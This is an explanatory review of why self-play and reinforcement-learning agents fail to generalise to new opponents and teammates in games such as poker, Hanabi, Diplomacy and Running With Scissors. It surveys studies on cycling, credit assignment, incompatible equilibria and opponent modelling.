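The defender can always win from a position with $\phi$ below 1 by destroying whichever set has the higher $\phi$. The best attacker makes the $\phi$ of the two sets as equal as possible.

Raghu and colleagues trained defenders against this attacker, and the defenders did significantly worse when tested against an easier one, whose smaller set held only 10% to 40% of the total danger. This is probably because defenders learn very little from even splits. Suppose the total is 0.8. If the attacker splits it into 0.4 and 0.4, either choice leaves 0.4, which doubles to 0.8 as the pieces move up. If the split is 0.6 and 0.2, the right choice leaves 0.2, which doubles to 0.4, but the wrong one leaves 0.6, which doubles to 1.2, and the attacker can force a win. Trained defenders sometimes rated an empty set as more dangerous than a set with a piece in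 it.

Defenders that trained alongside a learning attacker did noticeably better against the easier attacker, although they had never met it either. A learning attacker presumably makes uneven splits while it is still improving. Nothing is hidden in this game, but *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports a similar result for a card game with hidden hands. Agents that trained against their current version did better than agents that trained only against a fixed strategy called Smart, even when the test opponent was Smart. The paper suggests this happened because Smart kept leading the game into the same few kinds of position. So although training agents together can narrow their experience, training them against a fixed opponent can be worse.

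### Cycling

In a non-transitive game, agents can keep improving against their current opponents without getting better overall. For example, if a rock-paper-scissors agent always switches to the best response to its latest opponent, and the opponent then copies it, the agent will keep cycling through the same three moves.

| Stage | Opponent plays | Agent switches to | Result against the previous stage's opponent |
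|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | |
| 2 | Paper | Scissors | Loses to rock |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | Loses to paper |
| 4 | Rock | Paper | Loses to scissors |

At stage 2 the agent drops paper, which it had just learned to play against rock, and by stage 4 it is back where it started. Its moves over a full cycle average out to the equilibrium of one third each, but its policy at any one stage is easy to beat. Regularised self-play, which limits how much each update can change the policy, can damp this cycle.

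In Running With Scissors, an agent could in principle keep all three counter-strategies and scout its opponent to choose between them. But while every opponent collects paper, its reward doesn't depend on knowing how to counter rock. As training continues to change the network's weights, it can overwrite the unused counter-strategy.

Experiments have shown this kind of forgetting. Gleave and colleagues retrained a simulated runner against an adversary, and it forgot how to deal with the normal blocker. Raghu and colleagues found that moving a defender from a board with few levels to one with more could also make new learning interfere with old, though the change helped on easier settings. Neither experiment shows agents going through a full cycle. Vezhnevets and colleagues infer from how their games work that standard agents are likely to cycle.

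In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, agents that practised against saved earlier versions of themselves did slightly worse than agents that faced only their current selves. This practice should have helped if forgetting old opponents were the main problem. The paper suggests that the agents used part of a short training run practising against mistakes they could already punish, and that the variety might help in longer training. Big 2 may also have less of a rock-paper-scissors structure than games designed around one.

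### Strategies that take many steps

A strategy such as "collect paper" earns its full reward only if the agent can carry it out. While the agent is still unskilled, a simpler habit may earn more, and training then reinforces that habit. The opponents may also change before the agent has mastered the strategy, so that practising it no longer increases the agent's reward.

*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) separates the difficulty of choosing a strategy from the difficulty of carrying it out. It turns every decision in two small card games, Kuhn poker and a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, into a walk across a grid. To bet, for example, a player has to reach the "bet" square in exactly 10 or 20 moves. A player who misses every square forfeits the game, which is penalised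 more heavily than any ordinary loss. The players cannot see or obstruct each other while they walk, so the strategic problem is the same as in the original card game.

Walks quickly become harder to discover by chance as they get longer. If only one route leads to a square and an agent chooses among four directions at random, it completes a 10-move route about once in a million attempts and a 20-move route about once in a trillion. Several routes would improve these odds, but longer walks would still be much harder to find.

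Without the walks, self-play reached low exploitability in both games. With 10-move walks, its exploitability in Goofspiel stalled at roughly 4 to 6. With 20-move walks, it stayed at about 6, and the agents learned nothing useful. The researchers then let agents start some or all of their training episodes from positions in 1,000 recorded games. In these games, a scripted player chose its cards or bets at random but always walked correctly. The recordings therefore contained no good strategy to copy, yet agents that started from them reached much lower exploitability with the same amount of training.

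The experiment shows that self-play can fail to find good strategies just because they take a long time to carry out. It does not show agents abandoning a strategy they had half learned. The closest evidence for that comes from Vezhnevets and colleagues, who found that self-play agents chose the right item but collected little of it. But caution against strong opponents could also explain this.

### Confused credit

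When an agent loses, it may have chosen the wrong strategy or carried out the right one badly. Suppose it collects rocks and meets an opponent who has collected paper. It should learn to choose rock less often against such opponents, while staying just as good at collecting rocks when they are needed. A "flat" policy, which has no separate parts for choosing and executing, has difficulty changing how it chooses without also changing how it executes.

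A simple model shows the problem. Let $c$ be the probability that the agent chooses rock, $e$ its skill at collecting rocks, from 0 to 1, and $m$ the average payoff of a perfectly executed rock strategy against the current opponents. If reward grows in proportion to skill, rock contributes

$$J = c\,e\,m, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial c} = e\,m, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial e} = c\,m.$$

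If most opponents collect paper, $m$ is negative and so are both derivatives. Training then reduces both the probability of choosing rock and the agent's skill at collecting it. When the opponents switch to scissors, rock becomes the right choice, but the agent has to relearn how to collect it.

The scoring rule in Running With Scissors confuses credit for skills with credit for choices, because an agent that collects more rocks loses more against an opponent committed to paper. This makes cycling between strategies more harmful, since each change of strategy can undo the agent's skills as well as its choices.

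The evidence that this happens in trained agents is indirect. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained one standard design whose reward estimates could draw on the opponent's hidden information, but it scored barely above chance against held-out opponents, so better estimates were not enough. Their hierarchical agent, OPRE, learns which strategy to choose separately from how to carry it out. A version that mixed these learning signals generalised significantly worse, which supports the explanation, but only for this design.

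Credit can also be noisy because good play in hidden-information games is often random. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with matching pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. If the second player could see the first player's choice, they would always pick the other side, and the result would never vary. Because they can't, they should choose at random. Heads then earns the first player exactly 0 on average, but every game returns +1 or −1. Even a perfect estimate of the average result does not remove this noise from the usual training signal.

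In single-agent learning, much of a policy's randomness serves exploration and fades as the agent improves, but at an equilibrium with hidden information it remains. Self-play training has access to both players' policies, so the learning algorithm can average over all the moves a player might have made instead of using only the one that was played. In medium-sized games, this reduced exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned standard methods. Noisy credit assignment therefore makes policies measurably more exploitable, although this is a separate problem from confusing choice with execution.

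### Incompatible equilibria

If two separate training runs each reach an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, player 1's policy from one run and player 2's policy from the other also form an equilibrium. This does not hold for games in general. In the earlier matching game, for example, the A-player and the B-player scored nothing together.

*Off-Belief Learning* tests a similar conflict in a game where the two agents have to communicate. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can tell Bob which it is by leaving a light on or off. She can also let him see the pet for a 5-point penalty, or quit for 1 point. Bob then guesses, for +10 or −10, or quits for half a point. Some self-play pairs learned that "on" means dog and others that it means cat. The paper calls such a convention an "arbitrary handshake". When agents from different pairs played together, about half the pairings scored +10 and the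 other half −10.

This Bob has practised with every signal he receives, unlike the Bob who had learned only a few bulbs. Training on more varied positions would not teach him which meaning a new Alice has in mind. Off-belief learning avoids the problem by training agents to interpret past actions as if a random player had made them. Bob then learns nothing from the light, so Alice gives up some reward to show him the pet, and the pair earns 5 whether or not they trained together.

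Teammates do not always develop handshakes. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) trained teams of two drones that chase moving targets and two observers that help the drones see them. Agents in one group kept the same teammates throughout training, while in the other group the teammates' learning algorithms changed from episode to episode. LeRoy and Kolb then replaced one agent per episode with a policy trained by an algorithm that neither group had trained with.

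| Training | Mean reward with familiar teammates | Mean reward with one new teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Same teammates throughout | 125 | 129 |
| Changing teammates | 153 | 175 |

The agents with constant teammates did not lose reward when a stranger joined. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that the teammates' own learning had provided enough variety. But the standard deviations were between 141 and 181, so the results don't establish whether changing teammates helps. The study also covers only one game and one kind of newcomer, and most of the team stayed familiar. Still, it shows that handshakes are not inevitable, as do the small joint policy correlation losses in the gathering game.

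With three or more players, equilibrium policies can fail even in a zero-sum game. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives an example with players 0, 1 and 2. Player 0 either relaxes or defends, while players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or the other. An attack on player 0 takes one point from player 0 if player 0 is relaxing, and nothing if player 0 is defending. If only one of players 1 and 2 attacks the other, that player takes one point from the other. If they attack each other, neither gains.

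Suppose player 0 relaxes while the other two attack each other. Everyone scores 0, and no player can gain by changing its policy alone. If player 1 attacked player 0 instead, it would win a point from player 0 but lose one to player 2. If player 0 keeps this policy against two new opponents who both attack it, it loses 2 points and they gain 1 each. Player 0 learned an equilibrium policy, but relaxing was safe only because its training partners were attacking each other.

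MacQueen and Wright call the possible loss vulnerability. If $s$ is the set of policies that emerges from training and $S'_{-i}$ contains the policies that newcomers might use, player $i$'s vulnerability is

$$\text{Vul}_i(s, S'_{-i}) = u_i(s) - \min_{s'_{-i} \in S'_{-i}} u_i(s_i, s'_{-i}),$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s average payoff. They prove that this loss is small under two conditions. The game must be close to a sum of separate two-player games, each with a constant total payoff. An equilibrium of the whole game must also be close to an equilibrium in each of those two-player games. If $\delta$ measures the error in the first condition and $\gamma$ the error in the second, then for $n$ players

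$$\text{Vul}_i \le (n-1)\gamma + 2\delta.$$

The attack game is exactly a sum of two-player games, so $\delta = 0$. But player 1 could gain a point in its separate game against player 0, so $\gamma = 1$. The bound is 2 × 1 = 2, which equals player 0's loss. The theorem covers self-play with "no-regret" algorithms, whose average result in training approaches that of the best single strategy in hindsight. It also accounts for another hazard, that learners who train together can coordinate through their shared history and lose this coordination when they play strangers.

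In three-player Leduc poker, MacQueen and Wright found average values of $\delta$ = 0.009 and $\gamma$ = 0.004 among policies from separate self-play runs. These values give a bound of about 0.026 on losses, and the bounds averaged 2.5 times the measured losses. A toy version of Hanabi, where self-play policies do badly with partners they did not train with, had much higher values. They conjecture that full multiplayer Texas hold'em resembles Leduc in this respect, which would help explain why self-play has worked there. They measured poker losses only against other self-play policies, so the figures do not cover play against people or adversaries.

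Results from Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, fit the theory. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), the self-play agent DORA was superhuman in a two-player zero-sum version but played poorly with agents other than itself in the full seven-player game. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) found that stopping self-play early helped agents do better against human-like players, which suggests that further training moved them away from human conventions. The seven-player game is also much larger, so comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of the number of equilibria.

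### Beliefs fitted to one opponent

Hidden information adds a way to fail in a situation that the agent has seen thousands of times. Suppose a poker opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand. In training, the opponent bets every strong hand and a third of the weak ones. After a bet, the probability of a strong hand is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.75.$$

The agent holds a hand that beats only bluffs, which make up a quarter of the opponent's bets. Calling risks 1 to win 2, so it is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 on average, and the agent correctly learns to fold.

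A new opponent then bets every hand. A bet now leaves the probability of a strong hand at 50%, so calling is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The agent still folds and gives up an average of 0.5 each time. The cards, the pot and the bet look the same as before. In general, if the opponent bluffs with a proportion $b$ of its weak hands, calling is worth $(2b - 1)/(1 + b)$, which is positive when $b$ is more than one half.

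The error comes from applying Bayes' rule with the wrong opponent's policy. Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022) point out in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* that the calculation requires knowing the other player's policy. Local best response can look that policy up because its opponent is fixed. A network trained in self-play can learn the right reaction to its training opponent's bets without working out the policy, so its reactions depend on that opponent's habits.

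Hanabi provides direct evidence that the same information can mean different things from different players. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) analysed games between people and three AI partners. For each card a person played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. This chance averaged between 38% and 41% with each partner. The plays actually failed 34.4% of the time with a partner called Outer, but only 14.4% of the time with one of the two partners that choose hints by reasoning about intent, so that partner's choice of hint conveyed more than the literal words.

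Partners were assigned at random, and the contrast with Outer also appeared among people who had played with more than one partner. Two participants made over half of the plays, so the exact percentages may not be typical. Still, a player who trusted Outer's hints as much as the other partner's would be overconfident.

An older experiment shows how a hidden opponent can exploit an agent's beliefs about it. In *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* (Shen and How, 2019), an officer must decide whether a disguised traveller is a friend or an enemy. An enemy can walk towards the friendly base at first, then turn away once it is safe from capture. The average score of officers trained against a single opponent model fell from −11.8 in training to −16.5 against a new opponent trained to beat them, while that of officers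 trained against a varied group fell from −13.2 to −14.4. Variety changes both the positions an officer sees and what it believes, so the experiment does not show which change accounts for the smaller drop.

Lanier and colleagues trained agents in a game where player 1 makes a hidden choice and player 2 responds. Ordinary self-play brought exploitability close to zero. The researchers then started every training episode at player 2's turn, with player 1's possible choices equally likely. The rules and player 2's observations stayed the same, but player 2 was learning to respond to an opponent who chose at random, and exploitability settled above 0.7. Starting half the episodes from the beginning, and telling the agents which kind of episode they were in, largely corrected the error.

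Starting from unusual positions broadens an agent's experience beyond what self-play would provide, but it can also teach the agent the wrong probabilities for the hidden information. This distortion depends on the game, and Lanier and colleagues saw little sign of it in Kuhn poker or Goofspiel.

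## Does inferring what the opponent hides help?

Beliefs fitted to one opponent and confused credit both arise because the agent doesn't know what the opponent holds. Vezhnevets and colleagues designed OPRE ("Options as Responses") mainly to address confused credit. During training, the learning algorithm uses the opponent's observations to determine which response suited the situation. The agent learns to predict that response from its own observations, which are all it has when it plays.

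### How OPRE works

In reinforcement learning, an option is a reusable piece of behaviour, such as finding and collecting paper. OPRE has 16 options, each a response to one kind of hidden situation. The number $z$ labels both the kind of situation and the response to it. No one defines these kinds in advance, so the agent has to learn a useful way of sorting situations during training.

Write $x_{\le t}$ for everything the agent has observed up to step $t$, and $x'_t$ for what the other players observe at that step, which the agent cannot see. OPRE estimates its future reward as

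$$V(x_{\le t}, x'_t) = \sum_z q(z \mid x'_t)\, c(x_{\le t}, z).$$

The weights $q$ add up to one and depend only on the hidden facts. The term $c$ is the reward the agent can expect in a situation of kind $z$. Suppose the agent has collected papers and expects a reward of 60 if the opponent holds rocks and −60 if it holds scissors. If $q$ puts 0.9 on rocks and 0.1 on scissors, the estimate is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 60 = 48. These estimates can be accurate only if $q$ separates opponents the agent would beat from opponents it would lose to. Hidden facts that don't affect the reward can be left out.

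The same weights mix the 16 options into a target policy:

$$\pi(a \mid x_{\le t}, x'_t) = \sum_z q(z \mid x'_t)\, \eta(a \mid x_{\le t}, z),$$

where $\eta(a \mid x_{\le t}, z)$ is the probability that option $z$ chooses action $a$. The agent cannot follow this policy in a game, because it depends on the hidden facts. It follows a behaviour policy, which replaces $q$ with a guess $p$ based on the agent's own observations:

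$$\mu(a \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_z p(z \mid x_{\le t})\, \eta(a \mid x_{\le t}, z).$$

| Part | What it does | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | Sorts hidden situations into kinds | Errors in the reward estimate, and the gap between $q$ and $p$ |
| $c$ | Estimates the reward for each kind | Errors in the reward estimate |
| $\eta$ | Chooses actions in response to each kind | Policy gradient on the target policy $\pi$ |
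| $p$ | Guesses $q$ without the hidden facts | The gap between $q$ and $p$ |

A policy gradient makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. The gap between $q$ and $p$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_z q(z)\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$, which is zero when the two agree. If several hidden situations look the same to the agent, the guess $p$ that minimises the average gap is the average of $q$ over those situations. Before any scouting, and against opponents who choose each item equally often, the best $p$ therefore gives the three responses equal probability.

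This arrangement keeps a wrong guess from damaging the options. Suppose the opponent has collected scissors, so $q$ puts 0.9 on "collect rock" and 0.1 on "collect paper", but the agent's guess $p$ reverses these probabilities. Papers lie to the left and rocks to the right, so the paper option steps left with probability 0.9 and the rock option with probability 0.1. The agent therefore steps left with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, while the target policy would step left with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. V-trace, a standard correction, scales what the options learn from that step by the ratio of these probabilities, 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22. If the agent then loses the game, that result changes its skill at collecting paper very little, while the large gap between $q$ and $p$ corrects the guess.

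Vezhnevets and colleagues also block the policy gradient from reaching $q$, so that good or bad luck with particular actions doesn't change how the agent sorts its opponents. Other terms in the training objective encourage $q$ to stay with one kind of situation during an episode and to use different kinds in different episodes. They also encourage the target policy to stay varied enough to explore.

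The method is biased because it trains the options as part of a policy that receives the hidden information, while the agent has to use them without it. If the agent's observations don't contain enough information to infer $q$, the resulting mixture of responses may be poor. The training policy also gains nothing from scouting, since it already receives what the opponent holds as input. Vezhnevets and colleagues therefore trained a greedier variant, OPRE mix PG, which adds a policy gradient on $\mu$, the policy used in play.

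### Results against the specialists

Vezhnevets and colleagues tested the two versions of OPRE and two standard agents against the specialists in rock, paper or scissors. One standard agent was a deep-learning agent with a memory. The other had the same design, but its reward estimates could also use the hidden facts during training.

| Agent | Trained directly against the specialists | Trained in self-play, then tested on them |
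|---|---|---|
| Standard | Learned to win | Barely above chance |
| Standard, with hidden facts in its reward estimates | Learned to win, but did no better than the standard agent | Barely above chance |
| OPRE | Finished below the standard agent in Running With Scissors and close to the best in RPS Arena | Best |
| OPRE mix PG | Best in both games | About half of OPRE's score |

When the agents trained directly against the specialists in Running With Scissors, OPRE learned faster than the standard agent at first but ended up behind it. Vezhnevets and colleagues attribute this to the bias. The greedier variant corrected it and exploited the specialists best, but lost half the score when it had to generalise. Directly maximising reward probably ties the options more closely to the opponents the agent faces. The results for direct training come from six runs, and those for self-play from 30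 agents of each design.

Even OPRE won mostly by small margins, so it recovered most of the available victories but only part of the available reward.

A recording of one game against a rock specialist shows the OPRE agent inferring what its opponent hides. The players start at opposite ends of the field, and the agent crosses to the other side while the specialist picks up rocks. When the area with the rocks comes into view, the weights in $p$ change abruptly. The agent then collects paper and tags its opponent.

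The researchers also tested what the options had learned by forcing one agent to use a single option for a whole episode. They ran 100 episodes for each option against each kind of specialist, or 4,800 in all. One option mainly collected scissors, another rock and another paper. One was mostly for tagging. Some spent a lot of time watching the opponent, so OPRE did learn to scout despite the bias. A few options were near duplicates, so the agent had fewer than 16 distinct responses.

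### Which parts of OPRE matter

Vezhnevets and colleagues trained four altered agents in self-play on Running With Scissors to find out where the improvement came from. All four scored well below the full OPRE agent against the specialists.

| Altered agent | Difference from OPRE | What its low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| OPRE q-grad | The policy gradient also changes $q$ | Credit for choosing and credit for executing need to stay separate |
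| PureMix | Has the same mixture of options, but trains it with an ordinary policy gradient | Having options is not enough |
| Baseline aux | A standard agent that also learns to predict its opponents' inventories | Predicting the hidden facts is not enough |
| Baseline CC fact | Has OPRE's mixed reward estimate and learns $p$, but has no options | Sorting situations is not enough without matching responses |

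Baseline aux gives the most direct evidence on whether inference helps. Its network had to learn what the opponent was holding, but its design did not connect that knowledge to a choice of response. In this game, inference helped when the agent used it to choose between skills it had learned separately.

OPRE had the best average result of the four designs in the tournament among the 120 self-play agents, and OPRE and its greedier variant took the top 16 places. All but one of the agents with any weight in the equilibrium of the resulting table were OPRE or its variant. No single agent dominated. Most OPRE agents beat some of the others and lost to the rest, which gave them a higher effective diversity than the standard agents. The greedier variant's diversity was in between.

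This diversity could also explain OPRE's success. Agents trained only with others of the same design, so OPRE agents probably met a wider range of strategies in training than the standard agents did. Vezhnevets and colleagues mention this possibility, but their experiments cannot separate it from the benefit of inference. The designs all faced the same opponents in training only when they trained directly against the specialists, and plain OPRE did not perform best in that comparison. A cleaner test would train all four designs against one shared group of opponents and then test them on another.

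### How far the OPRE result extends

The specialists were an easy test of inference because three responses were enough against them, all worth learning in self-play. The specialists also didn't try to mislead, so an empty rock tile really was evidence of a rock player.

OPRE separates choosing from executing, but its guess $p$ is still accurate only for the kinds of opponent that produced its training data. Suppose that, in training, four out of five players who emptied the nearest rock tiles went on to collect more rock. The agent will learn to be about 80% confident in rock when it sees those tiles empty. A new opponent who takes two rocks as a decoy and then collects scissors will fool the agent, which cannot detect that its old statistics no longer apply.

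Training OPRE also requires access to the hidden facts afterwards, which is often impossible outside a simulator. Tuning the settings against the specialists may have inflated its scores, and the researchers tested it only on their own two games. In the much larger Melting Pot suite, OPRE came second of three algorithms and later came last. The original study is good evidence that OPRE's structure helps in a game built around a few distinct responses, but weak evidence that it would help in other games.

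### Learning an opponent's strategy over many games

OPRE infers what the opponent is doing within one episode. An agent that plays the same opponent repeatedly can also estimate the opponent's whole strategy and calculate a best response to it. To estimate the strategy in a game without hidden information, the agent only has to count how often the opponent makes each choice in each position. In poker, the opponent's cards stay hidden after a fold, so the agent can't be sure which of several positions the opponent was in.

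Bayesian Best Response, an established solution, draws a small number of possible strategies before play begins. After each hand, it updates the probability that the opponent is using each one, then responds to the average of the strategies, weighted by those probabilities. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) proves that this method can remain wrong permanently, even if the opponent never changes its strategy. The proofs use rock-paper-scissors with three sampled strategies.

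Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the samples are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). No weighted average of these can put more than 0.5 on rock, so the model never matches the opponent's true probabilities, however long the match. The error is harmless here because the first sample fits the opponent's play best, and paper is the best response to both that sample and the real opponent.

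It can be harmful in other cases. Suppose the opponent plays each move a third of the time, and the samples are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). This time the average of the three samples is exactly right, but Bayes' rule doesn't settle on that average. After 300 rounds with 100 of each move, the probability of each sample is proportional to

$$(0.2 \times 0.4 \times 0.4)^{100}, \quad (0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.1)^{100}, \quad (0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.5)^{100}.$$

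The products in brackets are 0.032, 0.018 and 0.030. Raising them to the hundredth power gives the first sample a probability of about 99.8%. The agent now infers that its opponent avoids rock, so it always plays scissors. It expects to win 0.2 per round but averages zero, and an opponent who noticed could beat it every time.

Ganzfried's alternative searches every possible strategy for the most probable one. Let $y_r$ be the probability that the opponent's own choices follow the sequence of actions $r$. The method finds the $y$ that maximises

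$$\sum_r (\alpha_r - 1)\log y_r + \sum_t \log\Big(\sum_{r \in o_t} w_r\, y_r\Big).$$

The first sum represents what the agent believed beforehand, with a number $\alpha_r$ of at least 1 for each sequence. The second sum adds the evidence from each hand $t$, where $o_t$ contains the sequences consistent with what the agent saw and $w_r$ is the relative chance of the cards behind each sequence. In Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king, an agent that bets with the king and sees a fold knows only that the opponent folded a queen or a jack, so the evidence from that hand is the average of the two folding probabilities. The expression is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum and a computer can find the best strategy efficiently.

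Ganzfried tested the method on Kuhn poker against 100 randomly drawn opponents, playing 3,000 hands against each. The older methods used ten sampled strategies per opponent.

| Method | Average profit per hand at the end |
|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 0.576 |
| Ganzfried's method | 0.573 |
| Bayesian Best Response | 0.557 |
| Respond to one sample, drawn according to its probability | 0.547 |
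| Respond to the most probable sample | 0.537 |
| Best-performing equilibrium strategy | 0.173 |

All the opponent models did far better than equilibrium play, even though Ganzfried chose the equilibrium strategy with hindsight. The differences between the models' results were much smaller. Bayesian Best Response came within 0.02 of the maximum without ever finding the true strategy, since a rough model is often enough to find the right response. The new method also had favourable conditions, because the opponents never changed and the agent knew the distribution they came from.

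Ganzfried's guarantee also requires the agent to keep making moves that reveal how the opponent plays. If it never bets, it learns nothing about how often the opponent calls. A best response to the agent's current model of the opponent may avoid the moves that would correct that model. The agent can try those moves as experiments, but it may lose money on them.

In *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022) address this problem with an agent that follows an equilibrium strategy while it gathers its first observations, then starts responding to its model. They used three-player Kuhn poker, where the agent needs six models because each of its two opponents can sit in any of three positions. Without records of earlier games, the agent earned significantly more than all its opponents, which included independently written programs and exact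 equilibrium strategies.

*StratFormer* (2026) trains a neural network to model poker opponents in two phases. In the first, the agent plays an equilibrium strategy but makes a random legal move 15% of the time, so that it sees how opponents react to unusual play. In the second, it learns to exploit them, staying closer to equilibrium against opponents who make fewer mistakes. Training uses 50 generated opponents, and the test opponents come from different random seeds. The same kind of generator presumably produced both groups, so success against the test opponents would show generalisation within one family of opponents.

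Larger games have too many hidden states for exact Bayesian calculations. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes Generative Best Response, which trains a network to generate plausible hidden states instead of listing them all. At each decision, the agent samples a hidden state from this network and uses Bayes' rule to choose a likely opponent from a pool of policies. It searches ahead from that state, repeats the process many times, and plays the move it explored most often. The pool is built by repeatedly training new policies against mixtures of earlier ones.

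The researchers tested agents trained this way with people in Deal or No Deal, a negotiation over books, hats and basketballs. Each player knows what the items are worth to them but not what they are worth to the other player. The best agents and their human partners reached deals about as good as those between two people, judged by the players' total gain and the product of their gains. The agents thus succeeded with unfamiliar players, but negotiation is partly cooperative, so the result is weaker evidence about play against someone who is trying to win. The agent can explain its partner's behaviour only in terms of policies in its pool, the same limitation that Ganzfried found in sampled models.

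### Predicting what the opponent will do next

An agent may only need to predict where its opponent is heading, not know the opponent's whole strategy. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* tests this in a game where two players race to collect food on an 11-by-11 grid and see only their surroundings. After each training game, the learning algorithm labels every step with the place where the opponent next found food. A network learns to predict these places from what the agent had seen, and produces a map of likely destinations. The agent uses this map as an extra input when choosing its moves.

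The network needs training before the agent starts learning to play. Otherwise the network's early maps are little better than noise, and the agent learns to ignore them and rarely starts using them later. The researchers therefore trained the network first on games between scripted players.

Against a food-seeking opponent not met in training, the agents with maps had an advantage of 0.31 to 0.52 items of food over otherwise similar agents without them. In well-trained cases, the advantage disappeared against an opponent that hunted the agent instead of looking for food. Such an opponent heads for the agent itself, so predicting its destination adds no new information. The maps also made little difference where food was so plentiful that both kinds of agent did well.

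The researchers then blanked out the predicted maps after training to see how much the agents depended on them. On the map with plentiful food, much of the benefit remained. The prediction task had helped mainly by making learning more stable, and agents without it sometimes failed to learn at all. On the map with scattered food, the agents relied on the predictions during play, especially when they could see less. An agent with an opponent model can therefore score higher without using the model during the game.

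Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues question whether any one kind of prediction suits every game. Their agent, MIX, has four separate networks that predict the opponent's next action, what the opponent currently observes, the future state of the game, and the agent's own future rewards. Another network learns how much weight to give each. Like OPRE, MIX uses the hidden facts only in training.

MIX was tested on Kuhn poker, a game in which three predators chase a prey that sees only nearby objects, and a fully visible food-collecting game. In Kuhn poker, MIX and an older method that predicts the opponent's actions and observations did better than the other methods against both familiar and unfamiliar opponents. In the other two games, every method generally scored lower against new opponents. MIX matched or beat the others in most of these tests, but a method that predicts future states did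 slightly better in one version of the food game. That method did worse than an agent with no opponent model in one version of the predator game, probably because the future is harder to predict when the prey can't see much.

How much the Kuhn result says about generalisation depends on how new the new opponents were. Suppose the agent checks with a queen and the opponent bets. The opponent always bets a king and bets a jack with probability $b$. Folding loses 1, while calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king, so calling is better if

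$$\frac{2b - 2}{1 + b} > -1, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad b > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The best reply to an opponent who bluffs with 40% of its jacks is therefore the same as the best reply to one who bluffs with 90%. A similar threshold applies to how often the opponent calls with a queen. These two habits divide the possible opponents into six regions, each with its own winning counter-strategy. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained the agent on six opponents and tested it on one new opponent drawn from each region. If the training opponents also covered all six regions, as their number suggests, the agent had already learned a winning counter-strategy for every test opponent and only had to recognise which one to use. The agent also saw the opponent's card after every hand, even if somebody had folded, which makes it much easier to recognise the right counter-strategy than in ordinary poker.

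### Practising on generated opponents

An opponent model can fail against unfamiliar opponents because it learned from too few kinds of player. In *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2025) address this by generating opponents that differ in strength and style. They train six policies at a time against one another and replace the weakest with a copy of the strongest. To keep the policies distinct, they use a classifier to predict which policy is playing in each game. A policy receives extra reward for moves that make it easier to identify. If a move raises the classifier's probability for the right policy from 1/6 to 1/3, the extra reward is proportional to log 2, or about 0.69.

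After 25 rounds, this process had produced 150 opponents. The researchers ranked them by how well they did against a player trained to beat them and kept 30 at equal intervals in the ranking, so that the training group included both weak and strong opponents. They also introduced their own opponent model, which reads part of the opponent's previous episode and learns to imitate the best responses found during training.

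Jing and colleagues tested several modelling methods in a predator game, a food-collecting game and the cooperative game Overcooked. Each agent played 900 episodes, and the opponent changed every ten. For most methods, agents trained on the generated opponents did better with unfamiliar players than agents trained on 30 scripted opponents or 30 from ordinary self-play.

The tests also included a simple agent that imitated the best responses without modelling its opponent. Several established modelling methods beat this agent in training but often did worse than it against unfamiliar opponents. If a model misidentifies an unfamiliar opponent as a familiar one, it can lead the agent to choose a specialised response that doesn't fit, whereas an agent without a model plays in a way that works reasonably well against most opponents. The new method of Jing and colleagues outperformed the imitation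 agent throughout.

That method needs more information than OPRE does. Its input includes what the opponent observed in the previous episode, so someone has to reveal the hidden facts during the test as well as in training. All 30 training opponents had fixed policies, and Jing and colleagues warn that agents trained this way may have trouble with opponents who keep learning.

### Recognising an opponent and knowing how to beat it

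An agent can identify an opponent accurately without knowing how to respond. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured recognition and response separately in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*. They trained a network to turn a record of play into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Records of the same policy against different opponents should give similar embeddings, and records of different policies should give dissimilar ones.

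The embeddings were good for recognising policies. Given five example records from each of 500 policies, a simple classifier correctly identified which policy had produced a new record 47.9% of the time in Kuhn poker, 57.8% in Leduc poker, 89.5% in a small version of Liar's Dice and 97.5% in phantom tic-tac-toe. Guessing would be right 0.2% of the time.

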